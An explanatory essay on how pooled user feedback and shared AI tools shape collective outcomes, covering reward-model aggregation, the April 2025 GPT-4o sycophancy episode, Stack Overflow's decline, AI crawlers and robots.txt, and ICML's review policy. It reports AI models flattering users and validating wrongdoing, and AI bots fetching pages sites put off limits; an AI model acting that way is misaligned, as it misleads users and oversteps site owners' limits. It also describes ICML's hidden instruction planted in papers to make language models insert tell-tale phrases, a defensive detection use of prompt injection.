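Users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users or paid raters choose between two answers to the same question. The developer uses these judgements to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. During training, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

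OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI combines several scores, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. It tests the new version on prepared questions, and experienced staff talk to the new version in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracks their ratings and usage.

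At each step, the developer makes a choice that users don't see. It decides whose judgements to collect, which answers those people compare, how to turn their comparisons into scores, how much weight each score gets, and which usage figures count as success. Together these choices make up the aggregation rule.

An online essay, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, argues that choosing which updates to launch works like another round of training. If a company keeps only the updates that bring users back, its models will drift towards doing that, even if no reward model scores for it. This effect is much weaker than that of ordinary training, because a company tests a handful of versions rather than millions of answers.

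### Sixty small gains and forty large losses

Suppose 100 users each compare a flattering answer with a frank one. The flattering answer is 1 point better for 60 of them and 5 points worse for the other 40. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the flattering answer wins by 60 to 40. But giving everyone the flattering answer instead of the frank one reduces the total benefit by 140 points, because the 60 users gain 60 points and the other 40 lose 200.

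Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people pick answer A over answer B with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the answers' scores. If 60% of people pick a flattering answer and 40% pick the alternative, the scores that fit this split differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. Switching to flattery therefore raises the model's reward by about 0.4, even though its users are worse off overall.

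The difference would still be 0.4 whether the 40 users each lost 500 points or only half a point, though in the second case flattery would bring a net gain of 40. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data.

Training can then turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour. Developers commonly add a penalty, with strength β, for moving the chatbot too far from its original behaviour. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.4/β). If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out flattering people half the time, it ends up flattering them about 98% of the time, so the 40 users who voted for frankness hardly ever get it.

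So far, we have assumed that the 40 people could tell which answer was better for them. If half of them mistake the flattering answer for the better one, the flattering answer wins 80 to 20 and the difference in reward grows to about 1.4, but the loss is still 140 points.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up. It also assumes that the developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a small penalty on extreme scores, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real developers have limited data and don't compare all answers equally often, so for them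 the result is an approximation.

The choice of answers to compare can therefore decide the winner. The example can be extended with a clumsily written frank answer that is 1 point worse for everyone than the good frank one. The 60 users then rank the flattering answer first and the clumsy one last, while the 40 rank the good frank answer first and the flattering one last.

| Answer | Preferred to flattering | Preferred to frank | Preferred to clumsy | Average |
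|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frank | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The frank answer now gets the highest reward, although no user has changed their mind and users still prefer flattery to it by 60 to 40.

The fitted ranking does match average benefit if individual users differ from the average in the same random way for every answer. This condition fails in the example because users differ widely over flattery and agree about frankness. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which most users of a chatbot for college applicants are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on user feedback would lead the chatbot to omit information that a minority badly needs.

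Developers can combine the same feedback in different ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for their best alternative. The alternative's accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can give control to the people with the most extreme views.

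### The flattering update of April 2025

Sycophancy is researchers' term for excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model. The best-known case involves GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led the model to flatter users and, by the company's account, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and to how current the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the clicks may have mattered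 less than this account suggests.

Giving more weight to user feedback can make a system favor flattering answers even if what users like stays the same. Suppose the main score rates a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks favor the flattering one by 2 points. If the main score gets 80% of the weight and clicks get 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

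Before OpenAI launched the update, some of the experts who tried it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But it did well on prepared questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

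The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. If The Decoder is right, the company overrode a clearer warning than it has acknowledged.

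By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update to its chatbot. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a *Times* passage reporting that A/B testers had liked the update but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Both can be true, because testers can favour an update on average even if a minority strongly objects.

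### Whether people prefer flattery

The largest set of experiments comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

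In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half received responses that approved of their behaviour, and half received responses that disapproved. Those who received approval rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model for similar questions.

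This is good evidence that a single flattering conversation can change people's judgement, but weaker evidence that they want flattery. The researchers instructed the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Few people would enjoy that, and many might like a tactful critic as much as a flatterer. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, because people often took neutral answers as approval. Each participant talked to only one version, so nobody chose between them.

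Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a smaller experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the agreeing chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

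Users may not know that they are choosing flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", at about the same rate as other participants described the critical model that way. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may be trying to reward honesty, but a reward model trained on such ratings would still learn to score flattery higher.

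### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day by then.

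That figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could select a model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Still, most subscribers had evidently switched to other models.

OpenAI in effect applied two different rules to the same small group of users. It gave them what they wanted in August because they cared a great deal, then overruled them in February because they were few. A count of daily users doesn't distinguish someone who slightly prefers GPT-4o from someone who would go to great lengths to keep it. Some users cared enough to build their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). Protests show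 how strongly some users feel, but they leave out everyone who was content with the new model or didn't care.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts in the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights.

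Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from both protests and classified them with a language model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings, so the percentages total more than 100.

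These people wanted a particular model back, which is different from wanting flattery. A model can be warm without being sycophantic. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whether an answer took people's side affected how far they thought they were in the right and whether they wanted to make amends. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to either. Protesters who missed GPT-4o's warmth might therefore have been happy with a warm model that told them when they were wrong, but nobody offered them one.

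Their attachment was also partly a product of the earlier training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could do. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Developers can't easily rely on feedback from such users, because the model helped create the preference it satisfies. The users' loss is still real, though, and the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around GPT-4o also had a practical complaint.

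### What OpenAI changed

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. In September 2025 it began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This put the company's judgement ahead of the user's choice, and the #keep4o protesters objected.

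Later models gave users more control, with styles such as "Friendly" and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had already argued that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. In the example of the 100 users, letting each person choose changes the total from a loss of 140 points to a gain of 60, because the 60 get flattery and the 40 get frankness. But if half of the 40 choose flattery by mistake, the total is a loss of 40. Personal settings therefore help much less when users misjudge what is good for them than when they want different things. The settings also don't help people outside the conversation, such as a friend to whom the user owes an apology.

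Hall and Hart's results, published in October 2026, suggest that ordinary chatbots still lean towards agreement, unless the default model in the study was an old one. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes might help but that solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which one small fix, telling a chatbot not to simply agree, reduced answers that supported a user's delusions by 73.8%.

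### Users or the rule

OpenAI's rule for training GPT-4o on users' clicks, and its decision to launch the result, caused the model to become much more flattering in April 2025. Users' tastes also mattered, since their clicks could not have pushed the model towards flattery if they had disliked it. Lee argues that AI models flatter because people who want agreement keep choosing the ones that give it. But users' tastes can't explain why GPT-4o changed so much and changed back within days, because its users remained much the same while OpenAI changed the weights and then the version it offered.

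The cause of the milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in models from seven developers is harder to identify. These companies surely didn't all choose the same weights, which suggests that users and raters share a taste for flattery. But the developers also generally train models on people's immediate reactions, which could explain the flattery too. To separate the two causes, a developer could ask the same users about the same answers immediately and again a month later, then train a model on each set of responses. If the second model flattered people much less, the timing of the question would be the cause. If it flattered them just as much, Lee's explanation would look stronger.

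Even then, the developer would still choose what to do with the result. A user sees one conversation and can't tell how a click will affect anyone else, while the developer sees the totals and sets the weights. Competition may limit that freedom if users leave a frank chatbot for a flattering one. So far, the experiments show only that people say they would be somewhat more likely to return to the flattering one. OpenAI's A/B tests reportedly found that users did return more often, but those tests compared two versions of its own product rather than products from two companies.

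## Choices that help each user and cost everyone

A user's choice can also affect other people directly, even if no developer counts the choice or trains on it. Economists use the term externality for harm that one person's choice does to others. In the textbook example, a factory owner saves money by not filtering the factory's smoke, and the neighbours have to breathe it.

Suppose 100 programmers each run into one problem a week. They can ask about it on a public forum or ask a chatbot in private, and the chatbot saves them 10 minutes. A public answer stays online and saves other programmers who later have the same problem a total of 30 minutes. When one programmer switches to the chatbot, that programmer gains 10 minutes and the others lose a total of 30. If all 100 switch, each gains 10 minutes a week but loses 30, a net loss of 20 minutes.

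The programmers in this example aren't competing, deceiving anyone or making a mistake. They could all read this calculation and still switch, because one who kept posting would lose 10 minutes without getting the others to post again. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike companies in a race, the programmers gain nothing from each other's losses.

If a public answer saved the others only 5 minutes, the same switch would leave everyone 5 minutes a week better off, and the forum would be just as empty. A shrinking forum therefore doesn't by itself show harm. To show harm, researchers need to compare what each person gains with what the others lose, and they have usually measured one much better than the other.

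### Better stories that are more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each person to write alone, to be offered one story idea from GPT-4, or to be offered up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered help.

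Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable a story was) than stories by people writing alone. Writers who could request only one idea made smaller gains of 5.4% and 3.7%. People who had done badly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and the most creative people gained almost nothing.

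Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were using software that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were closer to the average story in their group. The difference was 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of the roughly 8-point range in scores among people writing alone.

Each writer gets a better story, while other writers' stories stand out less and readers have less variety. But the raters scored each story separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone reading the whole collection would be worse off. Many readers might prefer 100 better stories that are slightly more alike. All the ideas came from one model, and writers using several models might have produced more varied stories. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* summarises research with a similar pattern, in which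 AI help gives people more ideas but may leave the group's ideas no more varied, or even less varied.

### Crowded topics in science

Something similar may be happening among scientists. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found about 311,000, or 0.75%, that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

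To compare the range of topics, the researchers used software to map every paper, placing papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that many scientists were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. AI papers clustered where data was plentiful, and a topic's popularity or funding explained almost none of the clustering.

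These figures compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it would without AI. The total range shrinks only if scientists use AI on a data-rich problem instead of studying something else, not if AI papers add to the research they would have done anyway. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of the years they studied came before chatbots.

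*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Research that used AI was more novel on both of the paper's main measures and received more citations, although much depended on how scientists used AI. Both findings can be true, because thousands of chemists may each combine ideas that nobody has combined before and still crowd into the few areas with enough data.

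### When every employer buys the better tool

Sharing a tool can do harm even if the tool is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for companies that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each company can rank applicants using its own staff, who make their own mistakes, or using an algorithm that is right more often but gives every company the same ranking. Using the algorithm can be the better choice for each company whatever the others do, even though the companies would hire better people overall if none of them used it.

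For example, suppose two companies each want to hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A company's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the software does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or third. A coin toss decides which company hires first, and the other chooses from the remaining two applicants. Each company has the following chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

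| A company's own method | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Software | 50.5% | 42.5% |

If both companies use the software, the one that goes first hires the excellent applicant 70% of the time. If it fails, the other has only a 50% chance of hiring that applicant because it uses the same faulty ranking, so one of the two succeeds 85% of the time. If both use recruiters, the company that goes first succeeds only 60% of the time, but if it fails, the other has a 70% chance because its recruiter judges independently. One of the two then succeeds 88% of the time.

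Each company does better with the software whatever its rival does, but both do worse when both use it than when neither does. The total is highest, at 91%, when one company uses the software and the other uses the recruiter. If the company with the recruiter switches to the software, it gains 2 percentage points and its rival loses 8.

The loss disappears if the software is good enough. If it ranked the excellent applicant first 80% of the time, two companies using it would succeed 90% of the time, more often than with two recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss a hiring market can suffer when employers act selfishly on advice, including advice they share. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in markets that fit its model, but leaves open how large the loss could be in other markets.

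### Questions that nobody else can read

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is a real counterpart to the invented forum. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, in countries where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were forums for advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

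Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to comparison sites. The true effect was probably larger, because ChatGPT may have drawn people away from the comparison sites too. Beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the decline was not limited to the worst questions.

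Since then Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions, according to the monthly counts in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The decline began before ChatGPT but was much slower then. Many programmers blame the decline on the site's harsh tone and its habit of closing beginners' questions. From 2016 to 2022, weekly posts fell by about 7,000 a year, from roughly 110,000 to 60,000. At that rate, they would have fallen by a little under half between ChatGPT's release and September 2026, but new questions fell by 99% in that time.

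How much other programmers lose depends on which questions disappeared. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that already had plenty of material. A chatbot can usually answer such questions, so one more public answer would have saved other people little time.

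However, the number of advanced questions probably fell too. If the whole site followed the Python figures, it fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200 by December 2025. Some of the people best able to answer them are also leaving. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing faster over time.

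Stack Overflow denies that the knowledge is disappearing. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that developers report asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers, and that its content helps to train AI models. PPC Land (2026) puts the archive at about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and notes that the count of new questions doesn't measure readership. But an archive gets out of date, and it won't cover a tool released this year unless someone posts about it.

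AI companies may still learn from the solutions that programmers now find in private conversations with AI, as they do from users' ratings. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the company owns this data, whereas any competitor could use a public answer. They also warned that a shortage of public answers would limit future models. So far, models have kept getting better at programming while public questions have dwindled. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can learn enough about new tools from code and documentation alone.

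### A file that asks crawlers to stay out

Since the 1990s, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, but search engines had a reason to respect the file, and owners had a reason to let them in, because search engines sent visitors.

Websites that fund their articles with advertising may lose readers to AI answers. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. If they did, each user saves a little time, but websites lose some of the advertising revenue that funds new articles.

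Many owners responded by adding rules for AI crawlers to the file. According to *terms.txt*, the share of text restricted for these crawlers rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than a quarter in April 2024 on the most actively maintained sites in the collections studied. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that by July 2025 almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. In the larger sample covered by SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), the share of files that blocked GPTBot rose from 12.8% on 5 October 2026 to 21.5% on 30 November.

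Bots have also broken the rules more often. TollBit (2025), a company that helps publishers monitor bots and charge them for access, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure had reached 30% by the last quarter of 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported on AI page fetchers, which load a page when a user asks a question. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of those identified on European sites reached pages that the sites had put off limits. This is a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with TollBit's figures.

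The rise doesn't prove that bots comply less than they used to, because it could also come from more sites forbidding them. If a bot ignores robots.txt and visits every site equally often, 5% of its requests break the rules when 5% of sites forbid it, and 30% do when 30% forbid it. TollBit also benefits if publishers think the file doesn't work. But *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), an academic study without that commercial interest, also found that compliance was selective.

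Some companies have openly weakened their promises to follow robots.txt. In December 2025 OpenAI deleted wording about following the file from its description of ChatGPT-User, its page fetcher, and it now says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same position, and in March 2026 Google documented that its fetchers of this kind generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all its bots respect it. The argument for an exception has some merit, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But a browser shows a person the page and its advertisements, while a chatbot may pass on only the answer.

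The file can't stop a bot, so more site owners now refuse bots' requests. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 18% of reputable news sites appeared to block an Anthropic crawler this way, compared with 10% of misinformation sites. In September 2026, Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, began blocking training crawlers and AI agents by default on new customers' pages with ads. In November, 13% of AI bots' requests received a "forbidden" reply, up from 5.9% in January, according to SEOmator.

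News publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land. Blocking may also hurt everyone who uses AI. If reputable sites block crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, chatbots will have worse material to draw on.

### Reviews that reviewers did not write

Scientific conferences choose papers by asking other researchers to review them. A language model can write a plausible review in a minute. A reviewer who uses one may save hours, but if the review is worse, that mostly harms the paper's authors and the conference. If several reviewers use the same model, their reviews may contain the same mistakes.

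Estimates of how many reviewers use AI are rough. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI in peer review. It also cites an analysis that estimated that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were AI-generated. Using AI to check a sentence is different from having it write the review, and neither necessarily breaks a rule. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

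ICML, another leading conference, surveyed researchers in November 2025 and adopted two policies for its 2026 meeting. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, but then had to follow it when reviewing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that no reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

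To detect reviewers' use of language models, the organisers then hid an instruction in the file of every submitted paper. It was invisible to human readers and told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance, and somebody checked each suspicious review by hand. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference.

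ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, whom the conference had required to review in return for considering their own work. The penalty makes reviewers bear some of the harm they cause others, which is the standard remedy for an externality. But it also punishes co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

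The true number of violations was probably higher. The trap mainly caught people who gave a model the whole file and copied its answer, and reviewers could have read about the method online during almost all of the review period. The rate of violations among reviews covered by the ban was also higher than 1%, because the total includes reviews written under Policy B, which allowed some use of AI.

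### Where there was a norm to erode

Writers' plots, scientists' topics and employers' software varied because people worked separately, not because any rule required it. By sharing a tool, they may lose some of that variety without lowering any standard, and they never made a commitment to preserve it.

Asking questions in public wasn't much of a norm either, since most people presumably posted on Stack Overflow to get help and stopped when they could get it faster elsewhere. Answering is closer to what Bicchieri calls a social norm, because experts who gained little from a particular question may have helped because they expected others to do the same. The departures that Ching found could mean that norm was breaking down, but experts may also have left because they had fewer questions to answer.

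Some companies now accept less of the robots.txt norm than they used to. They could reply that the norm never covered page fetchers, which hardly existed before chatbots, but OpenAI had once described its own fetcher as following the file, so its commitment did weaken. Peer review also had a norm that reviewers read the paper and judge it themselves, and the 506 reviewers at ICML broke an explicit promise. However, one year's figures can't show whether such promises have become less reliable.

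Checks and penalties like ICML's can help preserve a norm that people still accept. Where no norm has ever existed, it may be easier to make contributing quick or profitable than to persuade people that they owe it to each other. Cloudflare is moving towards paying publishers when AI companies use their pages in an answer. Stack Overflow is testing a site where AI agents share and verify solutions. If agents posted correct solutions there automatically, the programmers in the invented example could save their 10 minutes with the chatbot without making the others lose 30.

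## When the outcome does not follow from individual incentives

Knowing everything that each actor wants and believes may not be enough to predict a collective outcome. The outcome may depend on how the group combines its members' opinions, or on a limit that someone outside the group imposes. Averages can also be misleading, and some people knowingly act against their own interests.

### Three honest reviewers

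Suppose a company's policy allows it to release a model only if the model is below a capability threshold and its safeguards work. Three reviewers honestly judge whether each condition is met.

| Reviewer | Is the model below the threshold? | Do the safeguards work? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
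| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the model if the committee votes on each of the two requirements and then applies the policy, but holds it back if the committee votes directly on release. Each reviewer is consistent and has nothing to gain from either result. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

It need not be rare for a majority of a committee to accept each of two requirements while only a minority accepts both. If each reviewer independently has a 65% chance of accepting each requirement, this happens 13% of the time in a committee of three. Adding reviewers makes it more likely. In a very large committee, about 65% would accept each requirement but only 42% would accept both, so almost every vote would have this result.

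List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule can meet three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. The conditions are that the rule works whatever consistent opinions the members hold, treats all members equally, and decides every statement in the same way, looking only at the votes on that statement.

The proof is short for three reviewers. Suppose exactly two of them accept each of the statements "the model is below the threshold", "the safeguards work" and "at least one of those two statements is false". A rule that treats reviewers alike and statements alike must then accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the group also contradicts itself, because it holds both that the first two statements are false and that neither of them is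 false.

A company can avoid the dilemma only by giving up one of the conditions. It could give up the first by choosing reviewers whose opinions fall along a single scale. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is consistent if the members can be ordered so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The reviewers in the table would meet this condition if the third had answered no to both questions, because they would then run from least to most worried. But the second and third reviewers worry about different things. A committee of specialists may therefore be more prone to the dilemma than a committee of generalists who differ only in how cautious they are.

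The company could also give some statements priority, by letting either the votes on the two requirements or the vote on release decide the outcome. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a model is above the threshold but has working safeguards, the committee wrongly releases it 9.3% of the time when it votes on the requirements and 6.9% when it votes on release. If the model meets both requirements, the committee wrongly blocks it 20% of the time when it votes on the requirements and 30% when it votes on release. Voting on release is better if wrongly releasing a model is much worse than wrongly blocking one.

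Letting leaders overrule the committee gives up equal treatment. An executive who decides alone can always be consistent, but the company's view is then the executive's. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. In a case like the one in the table, however, an executive doesn't need that power, because anyone who can choose which vote to hold can get either result. They can also truthfully announce that a majority found the model below the threshold and a majority found that its safeguards work. To prevent this, a company would have to decide which vote counts before anyone votes, and keep a record of every answer for an auditor to check.

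### The typical company

In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Kirman argues that replacing a varied population with one "representative" individual is unjustified and usually misleading, even if everyone in the population is perfectly rational. Economists make this replacement in formal models. Hoover (2001) describes graduate courses in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, that open with a problem in which what seems to be one person plans for the future. People often do the same thing informally when they describe an industry as if it were one company with a single set of wishes.

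He relies partly on a theorem that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. It shows that the rationality of individual consumers guarantees very little about how much they want to buy or sell in total at each set of prices. The total changes without sudden jumps as prices change, it stays the same if every price doubles, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Otherwise, almost any pattern is possible. Total demand for a product may even rise when its price does, because a change in price also makes some people richer and others poorer.

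Suppose a large developer owns 100 AI chips and has monthly bills of $100,000. It rents out enough chips to pay the bills and trains its own models on the rest. A start-up spends $60,000 a month on renting chips. At a monthly rent of $2,000 per chip, the developer keeps 50 and the start-up rents 30. If the rent doubles, the developer needs to rent out only 25, so it keeps 75, while the start-up can afford only 15. Together they now use 90 chips instead of 80. A single company that used more chips when the rent rose would seem to want them because they were expensive, though neither the developer nor the start-up does.

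In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative individual exists only under strong restrictions on people's preferences. Companies that differ in patience or risk tolerance are unlikely to meet those restrictions.

This matters for policy because, as Kirman warns, a representative agent that matches a population's past choices may respond to a new rule differently than the population does. Suppose ten companies can each gain by skipping a safety test, nine of them $10 million and the tenth $110 million. The average gain is $20 million, so a $25 million fine would deter a company with the average gain. It would also deter the nine companies that gain $10 million, but the tenth would skip the test and pay the fine. Averages can mislead in Granovetter's threshold model too.

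The theorem establishes what can happen but doesn't show how often it happens. If companies are alike in the relevant ways, one of them can be a fair guide to the rest. A model of identical companies can also show how an incentive works without forecasting what any real industry will do, and the two-company race is best used for this purpose.

### One top grade

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel discusses a class in which the teacher allows only one top grade. One student gets it by writing the best paper. The paper explains why this student got the grade and the others didn't, but the teacher's rule explains why only one student got it. If everybody had worked twice as hard, there would still have been only one top grade. Working harder can help a student get the top grade, but the rule has to change for more students to get one.

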